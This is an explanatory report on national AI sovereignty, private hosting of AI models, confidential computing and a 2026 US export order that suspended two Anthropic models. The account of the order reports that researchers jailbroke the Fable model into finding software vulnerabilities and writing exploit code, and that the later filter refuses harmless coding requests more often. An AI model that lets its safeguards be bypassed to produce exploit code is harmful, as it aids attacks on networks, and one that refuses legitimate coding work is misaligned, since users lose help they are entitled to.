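# National Sovereignty, Democratic Control and Shared International Governance of AI

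## What sovereignty, democratic control and shared governance mean for AI

Artificial intelligence (AI) sovereignty is a state's ability to make and carry out its own decisions about the AI it uses and regulates. Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues recount in *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* (2026) that the term spread after February 2024, when the American chip designer Nvidia launched a programme to sell governments national AI infrastructure. A government that relies on a foreign company's AI depends on that company, and on the state whose laws bind it, to keep the service running and the government's data secret.

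Some governments respond with private hosting, running the AI on infrastructure they control so that the supplier cannot routinely see its inputs or outputs. States might also buy, own or supervise AI together. Either course raises a question about democratic control, which is citizens' ability to use elections, legislatures and courts to authorise, examine and reverse what the state does in their name.

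### Models, weights and the companies that supply them

An AI model is a mathematical structure that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. It consists of layers of simple processing units joined by connections, each with a numerical strength called a weight. During training, developers run billions or trillions of examples through the model, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the output is wrong. The main stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which more than 100 independent experts wrote.

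Inference means using the finished model. Someone submits a request, and a computer applies the weights to produce a response. Anyone with the weights in usable form and enough chips can do this without the developer. Chips matter more than they once did because newer "reasoning" systems work through intermediate steps before answering, which takes more computing power per request. A product such as ChatGPT adds filters, web access and a chat interface to the model, so a government that hosts only the model has to supply its own.

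Developers of closed-weight models keep the weights private and usually sell access to the models over the internet. Developers of open-weight models let anyone download the weights and cannot take them back afterwards.

Few organisations can build a leading model from scratch, because the data, staff and computing power cost hundreds of millions of dollars. A cheaper method, distillation, trains a new model on the outputs of a stronger one, so it works only if a stronger model already exists. According to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), the United States has 75% of the computing power among the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China has 15%. Companies in those two countries develop almost all the leading general-purpose models.

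Model counts show a similar pattern. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of its annual AI Index, lists 50 notable models from the United States in 2025, 30 from China and 5 from South Korea. The chapter's web version lists 59 for the United States and 35 for China, so the order is more reliable than the exact figures. "Notable" is a loose category that includes historically significant and widely cited models as well as the most capable ones. Industry produced more than nine in ten of the notable models. Even the leading countries depend on others, because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip.

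### Four meanings of sovereignty

Sovereignty was an ambiguous word long before AI. In *Rethinking the sovereign state model* (2001), the political scientist Stephen Krasner separated four meanings of the word and called sovereignty "a basket of goods that do not necessarily go together".

International legal sovereignty is recognition by other states, which entitles a state to make treaties and sit in international bodies. It requires no technology. The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which UN News (2026) describes as a forum where member states discuss how to manage AI, is open to governments that have never trained a model. Small states have used their standing more actively. Singapore and Rwanda wrote an AI "playbook" under the Forum of Small States, a group of 108 countries. In *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty*, Yew, Creasey and colleagues (2026) interpret the playbook as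 a claim that small states gain sovereignty through coalitions that pool demand and talent.

Krasner uses the term "Vattelian sovereignty", after the eighteenth-century jurist Emmerich de Vattel, for a state's freedom from outside authority within its territory. Many writers call this Westphalian sovereignty. The US CLOUD Act of 2018 strains it. As the London think tank Chatham House explains, the act lets American authorities compel companies headquartered in the United States to hand over data they store abroad. Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business have promised to legally challenge any order to suspend their European services, which Meinhardt and colleagues take as an implicit admission that their "sovereign" products remain exposed to American jurisdiction. A foreign government can also interfere by cutting off access to a service. In June 2026, a US export order led to the suspension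 of two Anthropic models, which the consultancy HFS Research cites as proof that the threat is real.

Domestic sovereignty combines an authority that people accept with that authority's ability to regulate behaviour in practice. AI can weaken that ability while leaving the authority intact. *Who Can Change Course?* (Tran, 2026), a review of the literature on AI sovereignty, gives two examples. A regulator may have strong legal powers but too few qualified staff to use them. A public service may want to leave its cloud provider, but its engineers may have to rewrite applications, move large datasets, replace the identity and monitoring systems and retrain staff. The state still has jurisdiction over the service but has no practical way to change supplier without disrupting it.

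Interdependence sovereignty is control over what crosses the border. Nobody disputes a state's right to police such movements, but it may be unable to do so. South Korea's data protection authority investigated the Chinese company DeepSeek after it sent South Korean users' data overseas without the required safeguards, a case that Yew and colleagues classify as one of interdependence sovereignty. Many governments go further and require companies to store data within the country. By the end of 2024, states in East Asia and the Pacific had adopted 77 such measures and those in sub-Saharan Africa 71, against 3 in North America, according to Stanford HAI's *Policy and Governance* (2026), another AI Index chapter. But Singh and Sengupta point out in *Sovereign AI* (2025) that a foreign company may still manage and access files that never leave the country.

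Krasner's distinction between border control and freedom from outside interference is useful because a data-localisation law can fully achieve the first while doing nothing for the second. The company that runs the local data centre may still have to obey a foreign court.

### From self-sufficiency to the capacity to choose

Governments apply the phrase "AI sovereignty" to projects with little in common. Chile and Taiwan invest in home-grown open-source models for cultural autonomy, France and Brazil are building up regulatory oversight, and Britain is backing its Sovereign AI Unit with £500 million. Stanford HAI's *AI Sovereignty's Definitional Dilemma* (2026), which collects these cases, distinguishes "harder" definitions, which require every component of a country's AI to be domestic, from "softer" ones, which require only that the government keep some strategic control and regulatory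 leverage over imported components. Legal scholar Kevin Frazier's *The Dangers of AI Sovereignty* (2025) draws a similar line between strong sovereignty and a weak form that lets trusted allies control part of the supply.

A serious argument for the harder view is that a supplier that can withdraw a chip or a model has leverage, whatever the contract promises. Stanford HAI concedes that, for this reason, the softer view may give governments a false sense of security. Frazier opposes strong sovereignty but expected states to move towards it as AI became more central to national power.

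Cost and geography limit how self-sufficient a country can be in AI. *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a joint study by the Brookings Institution in Washington and the Centre for European Policy Studies in Brussels, examines the "stack" of things that AI requires, from minerals and energy through chips, networks and data to models and applications. It concludes that self-sufficiency across the stack is infeasible for almost any country. Even the United States, China and the European Union, which it ranks highest, lack fully integrated stacks. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, also found that only a handful of jurisdictions, such as India, South Korea, Britain and Taiwan, have working programmes in all three of computing power, models and data, which are only part of the stack (CNAS, 2026).

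Tanner and colleagues recommend "managed interdependence" instead. A government would map its dependencies layer by layer, diversify its suppliers and require portability in its purchasing rules so that it could switch between them. Brookings discloses that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and TSMC are among its donors, and says donations did not influence the findings. Readers may want to consider this when judging the remedy, which keeps those companies in the market. The diagnosis rests on facts about supply chains that other sources confirm.

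Singh and Sengupta, who work for the consultancy Accenture, put the same trade-off into a formula. They imagine a planner who chooses a level of openness to foreign technology, O, between 0 (isolation) and 1 (full integration). Openness brings benefits that taper off, g ln(1 + kO), and a steady cost in exposure, pO. The planner gives weight α to sovereignty and 1 − α to the benefits of openness, and multiplies the exposure cost by λ, a measure of sensitivity to risk. Setting the marginal benefit equal to the marginal cost gives

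O* = (1 − α)g / (λp) − 1/k,

so long as the result lies between 0 and 1. A country that values sovereignty more, or fears exposure more, should be less open, but isolation is the best choice only at the extreme. The formula organises the argument and does not prove it, since someone has to choose α and λ. In a democracy that choice is itself political, and the formula has no term for who makes it.

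Stanford HAI ends its account of the definitions by describing sovereignty as the capacity to choose one's dependencies and, if necessary, reconfigure them. This is the most workable of the competing ideas because it makes sovereignty a matter of degree and can be tested by asking whether a ministry could change supplier next year and at what cost. It also explains why a definition should mention carrying out decisions as well as making them, because a government that is free to leave a supplier gains little if it can't run its services afterwards.

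### National control and democratic control

A state can gain control over AI while its citizens gain none. Citizens can also exercise control while their state gives some up, as when voters knowingly allow their government to share authority with others. The table sets out the combinations with simple, imagined cases.

| | Citizens can examine and reverse decisions | Citizens cannot |
|---|---|---|
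| The national government decides alone | Parliament authorises a ministry's model, auditors inspect it and courts can stop its use | A ministry runs a model on its own servers and keeps its purpose, errors and contract secret |
| The government shares or cedes authority abroad | Parliament ratifies a treaty creating a joint AI body, receives its reports and can vote to withdraw | Officials accept a foreign supplier's or body's terms, which neither parliament nor the public may see |

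The top right-hand case exists in practice. No state has more control over the supply of AI than the United States, yet Frazier wrote in April 2025 that its Department of Government Efficiency had rapidly deployed AI in sensitive government functions with minimal transparency about oversight. The danger is greater where elections and courts are weak. Stanford HAI notes that earlier talk of internet and data sovereignty gave authoritarian governments language to justify censorship and surveillance. Tanner and colleagues warn that sovereign AI systems can become tools for both.

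The European Union is the best-known precedent for shared authority. Its members signed treaties that created a common court and a common monetary authority, both of which bind them. In Krasner's terms, they used their legal sovereignty, the right to make treaties, to give up some of their freedom from outside authority. Krasner distinguishes voluntary compromises, which include conventions and contracts, from coercion and imposition, which leave the weaker state worse off. Under a convention, such as a human rights accord, a government accepts outside scrutiny whatever others do, while under a contract it does so on condition that the other signatories keep their side. A middle power (a state with substantial resources that does not build the leading models, such as Canada or Japan) enters a contract when it joins an AI body by treaty. If it accepts a supplier state's terms under threat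 of losing access, its situation is closer to coercion.

Krasner's test, however, is whether rulers consent. A treaty can suit every government that signs it and still take a decision out of their voters' control. Political theorists also disagree about whether any body above the state can be democratic. Much of the debate on AI sovereignty leaves out these questions of democratic control. Tran cites a 2024 study by Mügge, which found that European discussion of AI sovereignty had generally given more weight to jurisdictional independence and competitiveness than to the sovereignty of citizens.

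Tran proposes two tests for both national and shared arrangements. The first is whether evidence of a mistake can reach a body with the power to order a correction. The second is whether a workable alternative remains if that body decides to change course. Tran drew these ideas from a purposeful selection of 72 works and found that published national indicators leave both largely unmeasured. The tests are still useful because they connect sovereignty with democratic control. A parliament with full powers of inquiry can do little about a model that the state cannot replace. Nor does having three interchangeable suppliers make a state more democratic if nobody outside the ministry knows what the model does.

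### Access, ownership and oversight

Proposals for states to "share" AI often do not specify what they would share. Shared access means that several states may use a model on agreed terms. Frazier suggests tiered agreements in which states share by default and must justify any restriction. Partners that accept more transparency would receive more advanced technology. This access lasts only as long as the supplier honours the agreement. Open-weight release is more durable because nobody can take the files back, but the people who download them have no say in whether the developer releases the next version.

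Shared ownership goes further by giving each co-owner a stake in the model or the machines and a vote on who may use them, when to update them and when to switch them off. Europe has some experience of sharing machines through EuroHPC, a partnership through which European states fund supercomputers together. The number of state-backed AI supercomputing clusters in Europe and Central Asia rose from 3 in 2018 to 44 in 2025, and Stanford HAI's policy chapter attributes much of the growth to coordinated efforts such as EuroHPC. States can share a supercomputer without sharing a frontier model, however, and may still use it to run weights that an American or Chinese company trained.

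Oversight means setting rules for AI, checking whether developers and users follow them, or ordering changes. States can share oversight without sharing technology. For example, a government may help write the rules for a model that its own ministries never use. The lightest form of shared oversight already exists in the UN's scientific panel, whose 40 experts assess evidence but have no regulatory power. The panel stresses that countries differ in their influence over how AI develops as well as in their access to it, and that most member states depend on systems they cannot build, inspect or audit. A state could therefore have excellent access to AI without any influence over its development.

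These distinctions leave open whether private hosting can extend beyond one state, and whether shared oversight can remain answerable to national voters. A government that hosts a model alone has one legal system and one chain of command, whereas a group of states or an international organisation must agree on whose courts have jurisdiction over the servers and who may order a shutdown. Under shared oversight, voters can dismiss their own government but not the other governments involved.

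## How a government hosts an AI model privately

To host a model, a government needs the weights, chips with enough memory to hold them, and software that passes requests to the chips and returns the answers. A model with 70 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, fills 140 gigabytes. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so this model needs at least two, and more if many people use it at once. Some open-weight models have around a trillion weights, which would not fit in the memory of a server with eight H100s even at one byte each.

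An official's computer encrypts each question before sending it to the model's server. The server has to decrypt the question before the model can process it, so the text is readable in the server's memory, and the software may keep a copy in a log. Whoever administers the server can usually read both. Hosting arrangements differ mainly in who administers the server and which country's courts can give that administrator orders.

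Meinhardt and colleagues sort the big American cloud companies' offers into three tiers: clouds that the supplier runs with added controls, clouds that a local partner runs on the supplier's technology, and systems cut off from the supplier's network. A government can also download an open-weight model and run it without a supplier. The table compares the usual form of these four options, though contracts vary.

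| | Supplier-run cloud with added controls | Cloud run by a local partner | Disconnected system | Self-hosted open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where the weights sit | The supplier's data centre, often in the customer's country | The partner's data centre | The government's own site or another secure facility | Machines the government owns or controls |
| Who holds the encryption keys | The supplier, or the customer through an outside key service | The customer or the partner | The government or its operator; the supplier may keep a separate key to closed weights | The government |
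| Who can read prompts | The supplier, while the model is processing them | The partner | Cleared staff at the site | The government's own administrators |
| Who installs updates | The supplier | The partner, after checking what the supplier sends | Staff at the site, from files the supplier delivers | The government |
| Who can stop the service | The customer, the supplier, or a state that can give the supplier orders | The customer or the partner; the supplier can withhold updates | The government or its operator; the supplier can withhold new versions | The government |
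| Whose law applies | The customer's state and the supplier's home state | The partner's state | The host state, plus the supplier's home state for new versions and for any staff the supplier provides | The host state, plus the terms of the model's licence |

### Clouds run by the supplier

In the first arrangement, Microsoft, Google or Amazon owns and operates the data centre and adds software that keeps data inside a chosen territory. The supplier still controls the infrastructure, so the hosting is not fully private. Its advantage is that the supplier can offer its newest closed-weight models without shipping them elsewhere.

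According to Google Cloud's *Sovereign Cloud from Google*, customers can restrict technical support to staff in a given jurisdiction or with a given security clearance, and can keep their encryption keys outside Google's infrastructure. Microsoft also lets customers hold their own keys and revoke access at any time, which Meinhardt and colleagues say makes the data unreadable to Microsoft.

Storing encryption keys outside the provider's cloud protects stored data, but an AI model has to process the data it receives. Vincent Strubel, head of France's national cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, told a parliamentary inquiry under oath in April 2026 that a cloud can only process encrypted data if the decryption key is there too, and that the provider can then access the data (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 35*, 2026). Outside key storage therefore protects a ministry's archive much better than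 it protects its prompts.

Strubel also warned against relying on sovereignty scores, which the European Commission and Germany's cybersecurity authority have adopted. He argued that a provider is either exposed to foreign law or not. A fully exposed provider can still earn a good overall score for its other qualities.

### Clouds run by a local partner

France has gone furthest in putting a domestic company between the government and the American supplier. S3NS, which the French defence and technology group Thales controls, runs a cloud called PREMI3NS on Google's technology. According to Thales' *S3NS announces SecNumCloud qualification for PREMI3NS, its trusted cloud offering*, only S3NS employees operate it, in data centres in France. Patience (2026) writes in *S3NS & Sovereignty*, a report from an analyst firm that also advises technology companies, that Google probably holds about 20%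 of S3NS.

SecNumCloud, ANSSI's security standard for cloud services, has 1,200 checkpoints by Strubel's count. It covers a provider's nationality, ownership and governance as well as its technical defences. ANSSI's *Décision de qualification d'un service* (2025), which is valid for three years, attests that the S3NS service protects against non-European law. Thales says France is the only country that requires public bodies to meet this standard when they handle sensitive data.

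Every qualified cloud contains some non-European software, so the protection comes from who operates the cloud. Strubel said the makers of that software have no access to the data and no part in the daily running of the service, so they cannot switch it off. Updates arrive every day, and S3NS staff quarantine them, test them and examine the source code before installing them. Strubel conceded that reading code does not reveal every flaw. He also said that S3NS examines Google's updates far more closely than French ministries examine Microsoft's, which install almost automatically.

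Google Cloud says it designed the arrangement to keep running for up to 12 months if the connection to Google is cut. Strubel was more worried about a long interruption, because security deteriorates quickly without updates. A cloud can therefore keep running for months while becoming steadily easier to break into.

A ministry that uses S3NS still has to trust the company. Strubel told the Assemblée nationale that SecNumCloud does not protect data from the cloud operator. It relies on the operator to protect the data from everyone else, which is why it requires a European operator. The qualification also does not certify any AI model that a customer installs. Strubel said that no existing method can give AI systems security guarantees comparable to those for conventional software.

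The choice of models is also narrower than on Google's own cloud. Patience reported that in March 2026 S3NS customers could rent H100 chips and install models on them, but a managed AI platform was not due until the second half of the year. The platform would start with open models only, and Gemini, Google's closed-weight model family, would follow at an unspecified date.

Bleu, a joint venture of the telecoms company Orange and the consultancy Capgemini, offers Microsoft's technology under a similar arrangement. Clapaud (2026) reported in *Le cloud Bleu est là* that it became generally available in October 2026 with several dozen services and expected to have about a hundred by the end of the year. Microsoft's *Announcing comprehensive sovereign solutions empowering European organizations* describes Bleu's cloud as "designed to meet" the SecNumCloud requirements, which is a weaker claim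 than having met them. In April 2026 Strubel named S3NS as the only Franco-American offering with SecNumCloud qualification.

Amazon instead owns its European Sovereign Cloud through German subsidiaries and staffs it with EU residents. Meinhardt and colleagues put it in the same tier as the partner-run clouds but judge its legal protection narrower because an American company still owns it.

### Disconnected systems

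A government can go further and have the supplier's technology installed on a site with no connection to the supplier. *New innovations in Google Distributed Cloud* (Sambi, 2026) describes two versions of Google's product. The air-gapped version, which is physically disconnected from the internet and from Google's network, runs on hardware that Google supplies. The connected version runs on the customer's own hardware, and Google manages the software. Google says it cannot remotely access or shut down the air-gapped version, but it makes no such promise for the connected one. Both versions share the Distributed Cloud name, so a buyer has to check which one it is getting.

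Both the connected and air-gapped versions can run Gemini. Google already supported air-gapped customers when, in April 2026, it offered connected customers a preview of its latest Flash models, the faster, cheaper branch of Gemini. This shows that a developer will place closed weights inside a customer's building, at least for some models and some customers.

Microsoft's equivalent is the Sovereign Private Cloud. In February, Phillips (2026) announced in *Microsoft Sovereign Cloud adds governance, productivity and support for large AI models* that large models could run on it without any connection. They run on software called Foundry Local. Channel Dive noted that Microsoft offered the large models to "qualified customers". The customer owns the hardware, and Microsoft supports deployment and updates, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft expands Sovereign Cloud security with governance,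 local productivity and AI*.

The customer's choices during installation determine how much control it gets. Customers can manage the models themselves or use endpoints (the addresses to which software sends its requests) that Microsoft manages. Foundry Local also comes in two packages, one that the customer's engineers update and one that Microsoft updates automatically. A ministry that chooses automatic updates gives up some of the independence that private hosting is meant to provide.

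If the system is disconnected, staff must carry each update into the facility and test it there, and the supplier loses its usual means of spotting misuse. Hannah Merchant, a fellow at the Centre for the Governance of AI, calls weights on a customer's premises "a depreciating asset". She explains in *Sovereignty through managed dependence* (2026) that each new version requires new permission and another transfer, and that a government that does not get them falls further behind as frontier models improve.

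Governments keep many such systems secret. Known examples include Amazon's infrastructure for British intelligence agencies and a system in Malaysia that the local company DNeX operates. Meinhardt and colleagues report doubts about whether some "air-gapped" systems are fully disconnected from outside networks, and outsiders have few ways to check.

### Open-weight models on the government's own machines

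With an open-weight model, the government's engineers download the files, install them on a server and connect them to the ministry's applications. They can then disconnect the server from the internet. The developer cannot cut off access to the weights, and the government needs its approval for a new use only if the licence requires it. The engineers can also inspect the model and train it further on local languages or legal texts. OpenAI, for example, does not let customers do this independently with its closed models.

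A government that hosts its own model takes on the work a supplier would otherwise do. It has to fix security flaws in the surrounding software, add filters for harmful outputs, keep logs and decide when a newer model is good enough to replace the old one. Flaws in the model itself are harder to fix. Strubel pointed out that engineers have to retrain an AI model to repair it, whereas they can repair ordinary software with a simple patch.

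Merchant also objects that open-weight models trail the most advanced models, and that a government using them relies on developers to keep releasing good ones. Developers may stop if their most powerful systems become too valuable to give away, or their governments may restrict releases. The second objection applies only to future models, and a version the ministry has already downloaded may be good enough for routine work for years.

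A government that hosts its own model still has to buy the hardware from abroad. Nvidia sells governments complete "AI factories", which combine chips, networking and software, and says it can deploy some in as little as 90 days. Meinhardt and colleagues found such projects in 25 countries by June 2026. Nvidia's Nemotron models are open-weight, so a government could get both its model and its hardware from Nvidia, but it could still face high costs if it later wanted to switch suppliers. Moving to chips from AMD or Intel, for instance, can require rewriting a lot of code.

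### Confidential computing

Confidential computing lets a model run on someone else's machine without letting the machine's owner read the data being processed. An ordinary server protects data on the disk and on the network, but not in memory while a program is using it. A chip with confidential computing encrypts a protected area of memory with a key that never leaves the chip, so the operating system and the server's administrators can read only encrypted data. AI models run mostly on graphics processors (GPUs), so these need the protection too. Nvidia has built it into its main AI chips since the H100.

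The user needs proof that the protected area exists and contains the right program. Attestation supplies it, in the form of a signed report from the chip, and the exchange goes as follows:

1. The key service, which holds the key to the user's data, sends the server a random number *n*, so that nobody can reuse an old report.
2. The chip computes a fingerprint of the software it has loaded, *m* = H(software). H is a hash function, which produces a completely different result if even one character of the software changes.
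3. Inside the protected area, the program creates a temporary pair of keys and gives the public one, *p*, to the chip.
4. The chip signs the report (*m*, *n*, *p*) with a secret key that the manufacturer tied to that chip.
5. The key service checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate, checks that *n* is the number it sent, and compares *m* with a list of approved programs.
6. If everything matches, the service encrypts the data key with *p* and sends it. Only the program inside the protected area can unlock it.

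A ministry could use this exchange to hide tax records from the cloud company whose servers process them. A supplier could also use it to hide its weights from the ministry. It would deliver them to the ministry's building in encrypted form and release the key only to a program that can run the model but cannot copy the weights out. Both parties can rely on the same program if they have examined it and agreed on its fingerprint. The ministry checks that the program sends no prompts to the supplier, and the supplier checks that it does not expose the weights. Google Cloud advertises confidential computing on GPUs to protect both customers' prompts and model weights.

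If the supplier's key service is outside the building, the server may have to request the key that decrypts the model's weights again after every restart, and the supplier can refuse. An air-gapped host needs the key service, or the key itself in protected hardware, inside its isolated network.

Both parties also have to trust the chip maker. A design flaw could let an attacker into the protected area, and anyone who obtained the maker's signing keys could forge a convincing report for an unprotected machine. Nvidia, Intel and AMD are all American companies, so using their chips this way reduces a government's exposure to American jurisdiction but doesn't remove it. Researchers with physical access to a server have also extracted secrets from protected areas by attaching equipment to its memory. This risk matters most to a supplier whose weights are held in another state's building. Attestation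 also doesn't show whether the approved program is well written, so even an unaltered program may leak data through its logs.

Strubel told the Assemblée nationale that confidential computing was not yet reliable or widely applicable enough to replace trust in the provider. His agency has a stake in this question because its own standard depends on trusting a European operator. But he sells no cloud service, and his caution is consistent with the known attacks. For now, confidential computing works best as extra protection on a host that the government already has reason to trust.

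### What governments have bought so far

OpenAI for Countries began in May 2025 as the international branch of Stargate, OpenAI's American data-centre project. Meinhardt and colleagues counted 18 initiatives under way by June 2026. About half involved Stargate, six dealt only with education, and one, in Australia, was a separate investment in computing. The total is a poor measure of how many governments host a model, because a programme to put ChatGPT in schools and a plan for a national data centre each count as one initiative.

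Where the programme does include computing, OpenAI works with governments, telecoms companies and cloud providers to finance data centres that can run its models inside the country. The partner country gets local processing and versions adapted to its language and public services, but it cannot inspect or alter the underlying models. Of the arrangements in the table, this is closest to a supplier-run cloud, even when the building has a domestic owner. Countries short of capital may contribute something other than money, as Iceland did by providing data in a partnership to preserve its language.

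OpenAI presents the programme as a way to spread "democratic AI", in coordination with the American government. But Stargate's first major foreign partner was the United Arab Emirates, which the monitoring group Freedom House rates "not free". OpenAI responded that such partnerships can help undemocratic governments become more liberal. By mid-2026, OpenAI had shelved its Stargate project in Britain and was pulling back from one in Norway.

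Australia relies on American companies to operate the important parts of its government AI platform and its planned top-secret cloud. The AI platform, GovAI, serves government agencies and runs on Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds, Merchant reports. Amazon will also operate the A$2 billion cloud for top-secret material, which the government expects to have working in 2027. That project shows that disconnecting a system does not settle who runs it. Security accreditation governs where the data goes and which staff may see it, but the supplier still controls the machines. Australia has no other platform at that classification to use if its relationship with Amazon deteriorates.

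Commercial projects follow the same pattern. Under a A$7 billion partnership with OpenAI, the Australian company NEXTDC owns the facility and OpenAI's models run on Microsoft's infrastructure. Smaller Australian providers such as AUCloud and Vault Cloud do not host frontier models.

Merchant would let most government and business use in Australia go to the cheapest provider and reserve secure domestic hosting for sensitive work, while negotiating firmer terms of access with Washington and the companies. Building everything at home would cost more, and because domestic clouds would still need American-designed chips, Australia would depend on a chip supplier instead of a cloud company.

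Meinhardt and colleagues similarly find that, across the whole market, sovereignty products more often rearrange dependence than remove it. Nvidia, Google, Microsoft and Amazon have all given money to their institute, and one of the four researchers is a consultant to Google. The finding is more credible because it goes against those companies' marketing. Their advice that governments will have to accept some dependence on American suppliers is more convenient for the donors, though Strubel and Merchant say much the same. In Stanford HAI's *The AI Sovereignty Paradox* (2026), co-author James Landay compares the problem to changing cable companies, but on the scale of a whole country's AI.

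Hosting a model privately can be worth the money even though the government still depends on suppliers. A cloud operator can read prompts or stop the service immediately. If a chip maker refuses new orders, the existing servers keep running, and if a software supplier withholds updates, the host has some time to react. Private hosting therefore gives a government more confidentiality and more time to respond if a supplier cuts it off.

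### Cost, capability and delay in practice

Few prices for these arrangements are public, but Meinhardt and colleagues describe sovereign clouds as more expensive and harder to operate than ordinary ones, and Strubel told French legislators to expect European alternatives to cost more or perform less well. Small users are affected most. S3NS rented H100 chips only in groups of eight when Patience reported on it, so a job that needed two would leave three-quarters of the capacity idle unless other work could fill it. A supplier-run cloud can share the same chips among thousands of customers.

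The French cloud company S3NS used to need about six months to check and release a new Google service, and in March 2026 its managers expected to cut that to about one month. The company has an interest in promising faster releases, and complex AI services may take longer to approve. A government also can't host a model that the developer won't supply. ANSSI, France's cybersecurity agency, had no access to Anthropic's Mythos, a model noted for finding software flaws, when its director, Vincent Strubel, testified in April 2026.

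A European finance ministry might want AI to answer the public's questions about tax forms, look for errors in taxpayers' records, and analyse classified intelligence about sanctions evasion. Putting all three on one host would mean either paying for security that the public service doesn't need or keeping classified intelligence in an ordinary cloud. Orange Business has divided its own systems by sensitivity. Converge Digest reports that the company assessed more than 400 applications and began moving 70% of its internal IT to Bleu, but put critical data on a different cloud. Orange co-owns Bleu, which had not finished the SecNumCloud process at the time.

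The public chat service draws mostly on published guidance, and demand rises sharply before the filing deadline. A supplier-run cloud suits it because the ministry can rent extra capacity for a few weeks. People will type in their names and incomes even if told not to, so the ministry should remove identifying details from requests before they reach the model and keep logs only briefly. If national law bars any exposure of personal data to foreign jurisdiction, the service should run on a partner-run cloud instead. In either case, the ministry's engineers should test the application with a second model so that the ministry can change supplier by altering a setting rather than rebuilding the service.

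Taxpayers' records need more protection, because the model would have to read them in bulk and storing encryption keys outside the cloud does not hide data during processing. The French government told the Assemblée nationale that it uses qualified clouds for the state's most sensitive data to keep that data out of reach of extraterritorial laws. For now, the ministry would probably run an open-weight model on a cloud like S3NS. It could test whether the model is good enough by running it on old returns that auditors have already checked and counting the errors it misses and the false alarms it raises. If the model passes, it matters little that it is some months behind the frontier. The group of eight chips is also easier to justify here, because the ministry can check records overnight and use the chips for other work during the day.

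For the classified work, only two of the four arrangements keep both the prompts and the off switch inside the building: an air-gapped system with cleared staff, and a self-hosted model on an equally isolated server. The choice of model is harder. Merchant argues that a model good enough for a task in isolation may fall short when adversaries use a stronger one, which favours a supplier's closed-weight model. If the ministry buys one, the contract should set a schedule for transferring new versions and require that the key to the weights stay on site. The ministry should also install an open-weight model on the same machines and have analysts use it regularly, so that they know how much capability they would lose if the supplier's next version never arrived.

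## How foreign suppliers and governments can still cut off access

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered the American developer Anthropic to stop foreigners from using its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic switched both off for everyone that night, and the controls stayed in force for 18 days. Rozenshtein (2026) notes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that the US government had never before used export controls to restrict access to an AI model. Governments that rely on American AI can now test their plans for keeping access against a real case.

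### The order and its reversal

Anthropic had released the models three days earlier. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that both are versions of one underlying model. Fable, the public version, has safeguards that block requests for help with hacking. Mythos has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to members of Project Glasswing, a programme in which trusted organisations use the model to find and repair software flaws. Less than two weeks before the order, Anthropic had announced that it was extending access to Mythos to governments and institutions in 15 partner countries (Winter-Levy, *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, 2026).

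The order was an "is-informed" letter, which the department uses to tell one company that it now needs an export licence for a particular product. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required a licence before Anthropic could send either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", in wording published by News Times (2026). Export law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. The order therefore applied to Anthropic's foreign employees as well as to customers abroad.

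Anthropic received the letter at 5:21 p.m., according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers, including Americans. It also asked Amazon's cloud business to revoke access for "all users in all regions", LBC reported. Anthropic's older models kept running.

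Lutnick gave no specific reasons in the letter. According to Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, an administration official said that another company claimed to have "jailbroken" Mythos, meaning it had got round the safeguards, and that Anthropic had refused a request to pause the release. The official said the model should stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences. Anthropic identified the other company as Amazon, one of its main investors, and the jailbroken model as Fable. Amazon's researchers had prompted Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

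Anthropic argued that this was routine defensive work. It found that three less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that all eight models it tested could write the same exploit code. Anthropic ran these tests itself and wanted the order lifted, but it named the models, so other researchers could repeat them.

On 26 June, Lutnick dropped the licence requirement for Mythos, but only for organisations on a list attached to the letter, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The list covered more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). Lutnick kept the controls on Fable and reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The same day,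 OpenAI said it would limit its new GPT-5.6 model to government-approved partners at the administration's request, as Wingrove and Metz (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*.

Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June. According to *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026), he cited Anthropic's promises to look for and report security risks, disclose malicious use, and work with the government on releasing current and future models. He reserved the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke those promises or circumstances changed. Fable returned worldwide the next day with a new filter, which Anthropic says blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but also refuses harmless coding requests more often. Although Mythos no longer needed a licence, Anthropic said on 30 June that it was still coordinating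 with the government on access for international partners.

The order made no exception for allies. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before release, yet British users lost the model along with everyone else. Axios reported that allies were uncertain after the shutdown hindered their cyber capabilities. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser, calling it "cartoonish" that an administration willing to sell advanced chips to China would bar Britain from America's best models. Some governments had anticipated the risk. ORF Middle East reports that in May a Singaporean minister told parliament that the government had no direct access to Mythos and that nobody should count on early access to every frontier model.

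### The security case for keeping the power

The case for the order starts with Mythos 5's ability to find and exploit software flaws, which Anthropic says exceeds that of any other model and all but the most skilled people. That skill can help a hospital repair its network, but it can also help a criminal break in. If the safeguards on the public version fail, an attacker may need only a few hours of access to find flaws that defenders will take months to fix, so any power to restrict access has to work faster than ordinary rulemaking, which requires public notice and comment.

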